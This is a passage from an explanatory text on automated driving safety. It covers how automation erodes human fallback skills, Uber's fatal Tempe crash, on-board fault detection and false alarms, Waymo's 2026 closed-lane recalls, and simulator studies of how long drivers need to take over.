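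The researchers separated the skill of reading instruments and moving the controls from the mental work of navigating and diagnosing faults. The instrument and control skills had survived fairly well. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the automation off, but when the group flew an arrival that way, they strayed from an assigned course only once in 48 opportunities. They missed 15% of the assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with 8% under full automation, though that difference could be chance.

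The pilots did worse on mental skills. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route, only one of the 16 made no significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude.

Casner and colleagues then introduced three faults after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots about them.

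| Fault | Mentioned a problem | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging behind the true height | 100% | 69% | 75% left their assigned altitude | 81% |
| Heading indicator showing the wrong direction | 94% | 63% | 38% left their assigned heading | 56% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% triggered a stall warning | 94% |

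Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. With the airspeed fault, which resembles the one on Air France flight 447, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off. Unlike the co-pilot on that flight, 14 of them responded to the first warning by lowering the nose. Half still set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

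About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew without automatic aids. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and set off more stall warnings (0.76).

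These results suggest that paying attention while the machine flies helps to preserve mental skills, but they don't prove it. Pilots who are easily distracted might have done worse whatever aircraft they had flown. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown by hand, and nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so it cannot measure how much skill they lost to automation.

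Other studies are less reassuring about physical skill. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school, and long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, did worse. Neither study repeated the test with hidden faults, so Casner and colleagues' most worrying result still rests on 16 people.

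If drivers resemble pilots, a fallback user will probably remember how to steer and brake, but is likely to find it harder to work out what has failed and what the car can still do. Casner and colleagues warn that even remembering how to steer and brake depends on having learned to do so properly. A new driver who lets the ADS do most of the driving may never learn these skills well enough.

### The Tempe crash and drivers who kept watching

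On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

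The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. At each change it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez took the wheel just before the car hit her, and braked afterwards.

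According to the NTSB, Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down and was distracted by her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers as a contributing factor. Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car some months earlier, and it rarely reviewed the video that would have shown drivers looking away.

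Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She said she had only listened to a programme that was streaming on her phone.

Vasquez failed to keep up the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain. Uber relied on her to catch software errors that the system itself did not detect, and the alarm came too late for any driver to prevent the crash. The car did not issue a takeover request as a Level 3 car would to a fallback user, so the crash is better evidence about supervising an ADS than about responding to takeover requests.

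Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether making sure that the driver looks at the road is enough to solve this problem. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably but needed supervision. After half an hour, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the way.

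Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told some of them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers in the main comparison (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with it.

The objects on the track were harmless dummies, so some drivers may have been more willing to wait than they would be on a real road. Most avoided the collision, but a backup that fails more than a quarter of the time is a poor one. These people had been driving with automation for only 30 minutes. A clear takeover request might have corrected their expectation, but the ADS cannot issue one for an object it has missed.

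### What practice can restore

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. There is evidence that practice helps with the physical part of the task. Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend targeted training for long-haul crews, or moving them between long and short routes so that they land more often. However, their study compared pilots who already had different amounts of practice, rather than assigning some to practise more and measuring the improvement.

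The evidence that training helps people diagnose faults is weaker. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the three faults no better than the others, perhaps because the training covers only a few familiar failures. The BEA found a similar weakness in simulator sessions, where crews more or less know what is coming and so do not learn how they react to surprise. Bainbridge had already noted that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. She recommended teaching general strategies, using events that the instructor knows about but the trainee does not.

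Airlines can at least order their pilots to train, but training is expensive, and even airlines struggle to get pilots to practise on ordinary flights. *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), an article from the aviation-training publisher Halldale, reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear setting off alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. At one large airline, 30% of pilots made excessive, repeated rudder movements after the autopilot disconnected on approach.

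Private motorists have no employer to send them for simulator training. They could drive manually now and then, and anyone whose ADS works only on motorways already does so on other roads. That maintains their steering and braking skills, but it gives them no experience of handling a radar failure at 110 kilometres an hour.

Extra manual driving also causes more crashes if the ADS drives more safely than people do. At the 2.8 added crashes per million miles from the Waymo comparison, a million people who each drove 1,000 miles a year for practice would cause about 2,800 additional crashes a year. If each of them faced one emergency takeover a year, the practice would prevent more crashes than it caused only if it lowered the chance of a crash in each takeover by more than 0.28 percentage points, which seems achievable. If they each faced one takeover every ten years, the reduction would have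 to exceed 2.8 points. The figures would differ on motorways, but regular practice on public roads becomes harder to justify as emergencies become rarer.

### Monitoring attention

A camera can detect that a driver is looking down and sound an alert. The idea is old. Bainbridge mentions a proposal for a computer to track operators' eye movements and check that they scan their instruments properly. Victor and colleagues provide good evidence that reminders keep people's eyes on the road. Such an alert might well have made Vasquez look up in time, and Uber added live monitoring of its drivers after the crash.

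Monitoring drivers' eyes has limits, since 28% of drivers in the same experiments crashed while looking at the object. A camera pointed at the eyes may also miss wandering thoughts like the pilots'. Monitoring therefore deals much better with the distraction seen in Tempe than with misplaced trust.

The drawbacks of monitoring a driver's attention depend on the level of automation. In a Level 2 car the driver is already supposed to be watching the road, so the main drawbacks are irritation, false alerts and a camera pointed at the driver's face. Making a Level 3 fallback user watch the road would remove the reason for buying the feature. A camera in a Level 3 car could more usefully check that the person is awake and in the seat, so that the ADS can stop the car early if nobody is fit to take over.

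Casner and colleagues suggest a more demanding version, in which people actively follow what the automation is doing, for instance by working out its next step for themselves. They doubt that people can keep this up with a system that seldom fails. Checking the machine can also be a burden. In a study Bainbridge describes, operators performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer's as well.

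### Keeping urgent tasks away from people

The remaining reply accepts most of the objection and changes the job. People are poor at sudden takeovers, but Bainbridge considered them impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Like the German ethics commission, she would divide failures by how fast they develop:

- If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds and gives no warning, the machine must respond by itself. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the system.
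- If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and shut it down.
- For failures in between, a heavily practised reflex may buy some time, but this requires frequent training on a realistic simulator.

She would have the machine shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. This option suits cars better than aircraft because a car can often stop. Ordinary motorists will rarely have the training needed to handle the middle group of failures, so the car would handle most of those too. How many seconds a driver needs is a separate question, for which there are direct measurements.

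Flight 447 suggests an addition to Bainbridge's rule. Its crew had more than four minutes, but the aircraft did not stay safe while they tried to understand what was happening. A task is suitable for an unpractised person only if the vehicle stays safe when that person does nothing for a while or makes a wrong first guess. Someone in a stationary car can take a minute to decide whether the object ahead is an empty bag, but at motorway speed a delay or a wrong guess could cause a crash.

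The evidence for this division of work is indirect. It comes from what goes wrong in rushed takeovers, and none of these studies compared two fleets that divided the work differently. This division is also the most expensive remedy for the manufacturer, which has to build a car that can handle its own urgent failures, with spare sensors, brakes and steering where necessary. Passengers have to put up with stops that an alert driver could have avoided.

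Giving people more time also depends on detecting the fault early. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing failure by compensating for it until the failure is beyond control. An ADS that keeps correcting for a dragging brake may hold the car straight, so the person inside feels nothing wrong until the correction is no longer enough. Bainbridge concluded that automation should monitor itself for unusual corrections and that its failures should be obvious.

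## Detecting a failure on board

A car cannot respond to a failure until something on board detects it. Three kinds of trouble need detecting:

- A part may break, like the radar in the car on the motorway.
- The software may misbehave while every part works, as in the Uber car in Tempe.
- The car may be outside its operational design domain, for example on a flooded road.

Broken parts are the easiest failures to detect because engineers know what a working part should do. Specifying the correct decision for every road in advance is much harder. Two international standards make a similar distinction. ISO 26262 (2018) covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including programming errors. ISO 21448 (2022) covers dangers that arise without a fault, because the sensors or software are not good enough for the situation. Hacking can look like any of these problems, and detecting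 an intruder requires separate methods.

### Self-tests, watchdogs and voting

Many electronic parts can test themselves. When the car starts, a processor can write known patterns into its memory and read them back, and it can repeat smaller tests during the drive. Engineers also choose signals that make a fault obvious. If a pedal sensor normally gives between 0.5 and 4.5 volts, a reading of zero means a cut wire or a failed sensor, because even an untouched pedal would give 0.5. Messages between computers carry a running number, which lets the receiver tell a new camera picture from an old one sent repeatedly.

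A watchdog timer detects when a program has stopped. It is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that runs down to zero unless the program keeps resetting it. If the program hangs, the counter reaches zero and the hardware restarts the computer or switches to a spare. But a program that produces wrong answers on schedule still resets the counter, so a simple watchdog shows only that the software is running.

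A sensor can also pass its own tests but give wrong readings. To catch this, engineers design the vehicle to measure the same thing through two separate channels. If one sensor reads a steering angle of 2 degrees and another reads 10, at least one is wrong, although the comparison cannot show which.

Comparing two sensors is useful for detecting a failure. The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air, but the control system involved in the two crashes used only one of them at a time. Boeing's redesign compares both readings and keeps the system from acting if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

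A system with three channels can outvote a faulty one. If the sensors read 2.0, 2.1 and 10 degrees, the computer can use the middle value and keep steering. This makes three channels attractive for a fail-operational system. Once one sensor has dropped out, the computer can again detect only that the remaining two disagree, not which one is wrong.

### When the backups fail together

Voting works only if the channels fail separately. Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that two particular channels both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the chance rises to about one in 10 million, a thousand times higher. Adding more identical channels does little to prevent common-cause failures.

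Weather is a typical common cause. Ice probably blocked several of the redundant airspeed probes on Air France flight 447. On a Lufthansa Airbus A321 in November 2014, two of the three sensors measuring the wings' angle to the airflow froze at similar values during the climb. The computers rejected the data from the working sensor because it disagreed with the other two, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. On the road, spray or low sun can affect several cameras at once, and the failure of a shared power supply can disable sensors of every type.

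Copies of a program also share its bugs. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket lost its main and spare navigation units almost simultaneously because both ran the same software, which failed when it tried to convert a number that was too large.

Having separate teams write the software helps less than one might expect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 people write the same program separately and ran all the versions on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but they failed together far more often than if their errors had been independent. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

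### How quickly the car must detect a fault

ISO 26262 expresses the deadline as a fault-tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car has to detect the fault and finish reacting to it within that time:

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

Suppose a faulty steering motor starts to accelerate a car sideways on a motorway at 2 metres per second squared, when the car is 0.9 metres from the lane marking. Distance under constant acceleration is half the acceleration times the time squared, so the car reaches the marking after about 0.95 seconds. If crossing the marking counts as the hazardous event, this is the fault-tolerant time interval. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car travels 29 metres in that time.

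The car checks the motor every 0.05 seconds. Its software declares a fault only after several failed checks in a row, to avoid reacting to electrical noise. The car then takes 0.1 seconds to switch to a backup motor, which steers the other way just as hard until the sideways movement stops. The table compares two settings.

| | 3 failed checks needed | 15 failed checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time to detect the fault | 0.15 s | 0.75 s |
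| Time at which the backup takes over | 0.25 s | 0.85 s |
| Sideways speed at that moment | 0.5 m/s | 1.7 m/s |
| Time at which the sideways movement stops | 0.5 s | 1.7 s |
| Total sideways movement | 0.13 m | 1.45 m |

With fifteen checks, the software detects the fault and switches motors before the car reaches the marking, but the car still ends up well into the next lane. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but leaves less time to react. The interval is too short for a takeover request to help.

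The interval depends on the traffic as well as the fault. A failed radar may do no harm for minutes on an empty motorway. But if the car is following another at a two-second gap and both have equally good brakes, it has to start braking within two seconds of the car in front to avoid hitting it. The radar can fail just as the car in front brakes, so a designer has to plan for the shorter time.

### Catching software that misbehaves

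Even when no part is broken, plausibility checks can test whether the software's picture of the world makes sense, often by comparing different types of sensor. If the cameras and the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, both detect a lorry 60 metres ahead and the radar detects nothing, the radar is suspect, even if it passes all its self-tests.

Other checks test whether motion is physically plausible. An object that seems to jump ten metres between two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart would have to be moving at 360 kilometres an hour, so it is more likely that the tracking software has confused two objects.

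Sensors also disagree when nothing is wrong. Radar may pick up a metal drain cover that the camera software rightly ignores, and a camera may easily detect a plastic bag that barely registers on radar. Designers have to decide how large a disagreement must be, and how long it must last, before the car treats it as a failure.

A runtime monitor is a separate, much simpler program that checks the ADS's decisions, rather than its sensors, while the car drives. The main software may contain neural networks that nobody can verify line by line, but the monitor applies a few rules that engineers can test thoroughly. For example, the car must not steer towards a solid object or drive too fast to stop within the distance it can see. If a planned movement breaks a rule, the monitor blocks it and starts a fallback.

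A monitor that tracked Elaine Herzberg as something moving towards the car's path, without trying to classify her, might have detected the danger in Tempe sooner. But it might also have made the car brake for many harmless objects, which is the problem Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent.

The monitor also needs its own information. If it uses the main software's list of objects, it cannot detect that a pedestrian is missing from the list. Separate sensors make the monitor more independent but make the car more expensive, and fog or low sun may still affect both sets of sensors.

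### Recognising unfamiliar situations

A neural network that identifies objects usually gives each answer a confidence score, such as 0.97 for "pedestrian". A low score may be a useful warning, but a high score does not rule out an error, because networks can give confident answers about objects unlike anything in their training data.

Training several networks separately and comparing their answers can give a better estimate of uncertainty. The answers tend to match for familiar objects and are more likely to differ for strange ones. However, running several networks takes more computing power, and networks trained on the same pictures can all make the same mistake.

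Out-of-distribution detection looks for input that differs from the training data. In one method, the software converts each training picture into a list of numbers describing its features. It does the same for each new picture taken on the road and flags the picture if its numbers are far from those of every training picture.

Researchers often set such a detector to catch 95% of the strange inputs in a test and then report how many ordinary ones it flags by mistake. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 1,800 false flags every hour. Requiring a flag to last for a few seconds removes some of these, but successive pictures are so similar that a detector that is wrong about one is often wrong about the next.

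Being unfamiliar is also different from being outside the operational design domain. An odd advertisement on the side of a bus may resemble nothing in the training data yet have no effect on driving. The designers may exclude snow from the domain even though the network has trained on thousands of snowy pictures. A car can easily check some of the domain's limits by comparing its position with a map and its speed with a maximum, and by checking the clock. A closed lane is harder to recognise because the software has to infer from a combination of familiar objects, such as cones and signs, that it must not drive there.

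### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly had this problem on US freeways (motorways) in 2026. Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was happening.

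Waymo states that the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the signs. For the Bay Area, it says that the ADS gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the ADS had recognised the roadworks but gave another hazard higher priority, the software would have needed to give the closure more weight, and a better cone detector would not have solved the problem.

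A person can be much better than an ADS at recognising that something is wrong, even when they are not in a good position to take over the driving. In May, Elliot Slade was riding with his fiancée in a Waymo when it drove through a construction zone with police behind it. He told CBS News that he could see construction signs and lights, and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

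Waymo's recall of 3,871 vehicles was a software update. The update improved the vehicles' recognition of construction zones, gave the zones more priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also let remote assistants do more once a car had entered a zone. NHTSA records that freeway trips began again on 25 June and that every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June.

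The problem returned in the autumn, with eight incidents reported in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

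In a different kind of incident at about the same time, a Waymo car tried to pass a moving roadblock run by the California Highway Patrol. The patrol sometimes slows all the traffic on a freeway by weaving a car across the lanes with its lights on, which gives crews time to clear debris or deal with a crash. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused when he first drove up to one, but he could see that overtaking was a bad idea without knowing the procedure, so he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

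California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesman told KQED that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed a recall for the problem with closed lanes on 19 November, while it was still developing a remedy. Waymo said that none of the incidents in the new recall had caused a collision or injury.

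The wording of the November recall again covers both recognition and response. Wilkins quotes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]". A car that enters a closed lane at speed has either failed to recognise the closure or given it too little weight. Either way, the car has not recognised that it needs help, so a remote assistant may not learn about the problem until the car is already in the closed lane. More remote assistance can limit the consequences of such a mistake but cannot replace the missing detection.

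These incidents do not show the detection rate, because thirteen failures in the spring and eleven in the autumn might be a tiny or a large fraction of the closures that Waymo's cars encountered. The June update may have made each car less likely to enter a closed lane even though incidents continued, for example if the fleet was driving more freeway miles. The DMV could still find a rare failure unacceptable if it put a car among people working on foot.

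### Detected, then forgotten

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car-news site AutoSpies, describes the crash that led to it. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times also reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

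The software had recognised the signal but then stopped acting on it. A human driver would normally assume that an instruction to stop still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer. The Uber software in Tempe similarly discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier movements. Detection in such cases requires stored observations and a rule for when the car may stop relying on them. Waymo completed a software update for the hand-signal problem on 6 November.

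Waymo's cars had made a similar mistake with school buses. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off, which the bus signals with flashing red lights and a stop sign on an extended arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but then set off again while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's update to fix this had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

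In another recall, the software detected the danger but responded too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads, a Waymo car might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane it had identified as possibly impassable. The software needed a different rule for responding to detected floods, since a more sensitive detector would not have corrected the problem.

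Self-tests and watchdogs would not have helped in any of these cases, because nothing in the descriptions suggests a broken part. Comparing sensors would probably not have helped much either, because several sensors can give the same position for every cone while the software misinterprets what the cones are for.

### Why most alarms may be false

A more sensitive detector catches more failures but usually raises more false alarms. When dangerous faults are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones, even with a very good detector.

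Suppose a car develops one dangerous fault per 100,000 hours of driving. Its detector catches 99% of these faults and raises one false alarm every 10,000 hours. The table shows what to expect over a million hours. The numbers are illustrative.

| In 1 million hours of driving | Expected number |
|---|---|
| Dangerous faults | 10 |
| Faults detected | 9.9 |
| Faults missed | 0.1 |
| False alarms | 100 |
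| All alarms | 109.9 |

Only 9.9 of the 109.9 alarms, or about 9%, are real. An alarm is therefore probably false, even though the detector misses only one fault in a hundred.

Improving the detection rate would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, which would still be about 9% if the detector caught 99.9% of faults. Reducing false alarms to one per 100,000 hours would raise it to about 50%. The car could achieve this by raising the alarm only when two different checks agree. If each check catches 99% of faults independently, both catch about 98%, so the car would miss about twice as many faults but raise far fewer false alarms. False alarms would fall by less if the same spray or glare set off both checks.

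False alarms matter most when an alarm triggers a handover to a person, because an unnecessary handover can cause a crash. With about ten false alarms for every real one, as in the example, handing over at every alarm makes driving safer only if a handover during a real fault lowers the chance of a crash by more than about ten times as much as an unnecessary handover raises it. If one in 1,000 unnecessary handovers causes a crash, more than about one in 100 handovers during real faults must prevent one.

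People may also learn to ignore alarms if they hear them often. Someone who uses the ADS for 300 hours a year would get an alarm from this detector about once every 30 years, which is too rarely to get used to false alarms or to get practice at responding to real ones.

But a car has many detectors. Suppose it has 100, each of which raises a false alarm once every 10,000 hours, while the whole car still has only one dangerous fault per 100,000 hours. The driver would get roughly three false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. After several years of false alarms, many people would reasonably expect the next one to be false too.

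A control room would hear alarms much more often than a private driver would. With the original detector, a fleet of 4,488 cars (the number in Waymo's November recalls) would produce about six alarms a day if each car drove for 12 hours. A real one would come about every two days. The staff would get regular practice at checking alarms and could look at the camera pictures before deciding whether to act.

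A car can respond to some alarms by running another test, increasing its distance from the car ahead or slowing down slightly while it collects more evidence, provided the fault-tolerant time interval allows it. Waymo's June update took this approach by making cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. A false alarm then delays the passengers only a little. The car can reserve takeover requests for alarms that further checks do not rule out, and should then show the person what has failed, which the cockpit of Air France flight 447 did not do.

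### Measuring what a detector misses

The calculation depends on knowing that the detector catches 99% of dangerous faults, a share engineers call its detection coverage. They cannot easily measure this coverage by waiting for faults to occur, because at one fault per 100,000 hours they would need about 10 million hours of driving to observe 100.

Engineers test fault detection by causing faults deliberately, a method called fault injection. They may cut a sensor's power, freeze a camera image, delay a message, change a value in the computer's memory or add a growing error to the radar's distance readings. Much of this testing takes place in simulation or on a test bench, where nobody can be hurt in a crash. For each fault, they record whether the car detected it and whether it reacted within the fault-tolerant time interval, and they count a correct alarm that comes too late as a miss.

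If engineers inject 2,000 dangerous faults and the car detects 1,980 in time, the measured coverage is 99%. Even when the car misses none, showing that the miss rate is low takes a large test. By a common rule of thumb, if the car detects all of 300 representative faults in time, engineers can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 faults without a miss.

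The mix of faults in the test also has to match the mix on the road. Suppose engineers inject 50 frozen camera pictures and 50 slowly growing radar errors, and the car detects all of the frozen pictures but only 60% of the radar errors. Coverage in the test is 80%. If radar errors make up 90% of these faults in real driving, coverage there is only 64%. Engineers also cannot inject a fault they have not thought of, so a high score may partly reflect an incomplete list.

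To measure false alarms, engineers need long periods of ordinary driving. Fault injection is unsuitable because every test involves a real fault. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once every 10,000 hours, engineers need about 30,000 hours of driving without a false alarm.

Engineers can also test whether a car recognises unfamiliar situations by creating them, for example by moving cones, covering a sign or driving a simulated lorry between the car and a police officer. According to CBS News, the DMV will consider lifting its freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

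The amount of evidence needed depends on how often the cars meet these situations. If Waymo tested 300 representative lane closures without a mistake, it could be fairly confident that its cars would enter fewer than 1% of closed lanes. But if its fleet passed 200 closures a night, up to two cars a night could still drive into roadworks.

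## How long a driver needs to take over

When an ADS detects a problem that it cannot handle, it may ask the fallback user to drive. Whether that helps depends on two lengths of time. The time budget runs from the takeover request to the moment when the car would hit something or the ADS would stop driving. The takeover time runs from the request to the moment when the person starts to drive. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, call the difference the takeover buffer:

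takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

A person who starts driving 3 seconds into a 7-second time budget has a buffer of 4 seconds to brake or change lanes. If taking over takes longer than the budget, the buffer is negative and the car reaches the obstacle before the person starts to steer around it.

### From the alarm to steady driving

Suppose the car with the failed radar asks the person reading in the driver's seat to take over. That person has to go through six stages:

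1. They notice the request, which may be a sound, a light on the dashboard or a vibration in the seat.
2. They look up from the book and at the road.
3. They put the book down and move their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals.
4. They work out what is happening, including who is around the car and why the alarm sounded.
5. They brake, steer or decide that the car can carry on as it is.
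6. They regain stable control, so that they no longer have to correct their own steering.

The stages overlap, since someone can grab the wheel while still looking for the cause of the alarm. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people took longer to move their arms to the driving position than to perceive and process the request to take over.

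Researchers do not agree on when a takeover is complete. Under the international standard ISO 21959, takeover time ends when manual driving starts. Some take this to mean the first touch of the wheel, and others the first deliberate steering or braking. Liang and colleagues prefer the later point, which experimenters usually identify as the moment the driver turns the wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down.

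How soon a driver touches the controls is a poor measure of readiness because it varies little with the situation. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which people took about the same time to get physically ready in different takeover scenarios, perhaps because reaching for the controls is close to a reflex. A driver with a hand on the wheel has reacted to the alarm but may still not know about a motorcycle beside the car.

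A driver who is looking at the road may still not notice what is on it. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) describes crashes in which drivers at a junction looked, failed to see an approaching motorcycle or car, and pulled out in front of it.

If the time budget runs out during the fourth stage, the person has to act without fully understanding the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), the preprint of Liang, Calvert and van Lint's review, calls this "rush control". A driver can turn the wheel deliberately and still be rushed, so a short takeover time may be a sign of danger.

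### Five seconds of warning or seven

An early experiment, *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), tested how having less time to take over affects people's driving. Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator of a car that drove itself at 120 kilometres an hour on a three-lane motorway. The participants did a visual search task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved away and revealed a crash blocking the lane. At the same moment, the car sounded a takeover request, either 5 or 7 seconds before it would hit the crashed vehicles.

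A second group drove the same road manually, without any alarm. The table gives results for the 28 people in the automated condition and the 13 manual drivers whose data the researchers could analyse.

| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Mean time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
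| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers who had the extra two seconds of warning took about one second longer to act, which left them about one more second for the manoeuvre. They braked less often, and more of them simply steered round the crash. Three drivers with the shorter warning were overwhelmed and unnecessarily stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

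Peak acceleration, which shows how hard someone brakes and steers, was two to three times as high after automated driving as in manual driving. The seven-second group appears to have braked and steered more gently than the five-second group, but the difference could be due to chance. Even seven seconds was too short to make up for the driver having been absorbed in something else.

Few people in either automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had left the middle lane empty, so this caused no collisions, but on a real motorway a car might have been there.

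The averages also don't show how little room a slow driver has. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers 33 metres every second. A driver who gets five seconds' warning of an obstacle and brakes after 2.06 seconds has 98 metres left and can stop with a steady deceleration of 5.7 m/s², which is hard braking. A driver who brakes after 4 seconds has 33 metres left and would need 17 m/s², far more than ordinary tyres can provide.

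These participants had some advantages, since their average age was under 28 and they had already heard the takeover request during a practice drive. But the researchers had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring, which probably made them more absorbed in the task than a cautious owner would be.

### The first forty seconds

Gold and colleagues measured how people avoided one obstacle, while Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, looked at how long people's driving remained unsettled after they took over. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers, aged 28 to 67, in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway at up to 70 miles an hour and then returned control for a minute at a time.

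After the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds, then a burst of them, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. This happened both on a drive where the automation switched off every six minutes and on one where it switched off when a camera detected that the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds or more. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 310 metres in 10 seconds and 1.25 kilometres in 40.

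Everyone in Gold's experiment therefore had to deal with the crash when Merat's drivers had barely begun to steer for themselves. Merat and colleagues suggest that about 40 seconds might count as a comfortable transition. They measured when steering became steady, and slightly unsteady steering is harmless on a clear road, so a driver who has less time will not necessarily crash. But the finding suggests that a person should not have to make a difficult manoeuvre straight after taking over.

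Drivers did better when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they were looking away. In the second case, their eyes kept wandering for up to 40 seconds and they controlled the car less steadily. That makes sense, because the automation was switching off when they were least ready to take over. Switching it off is therefore a very poor way for a car to respond when its camera detects an inattentive driver.

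### When nobody is in a hurry

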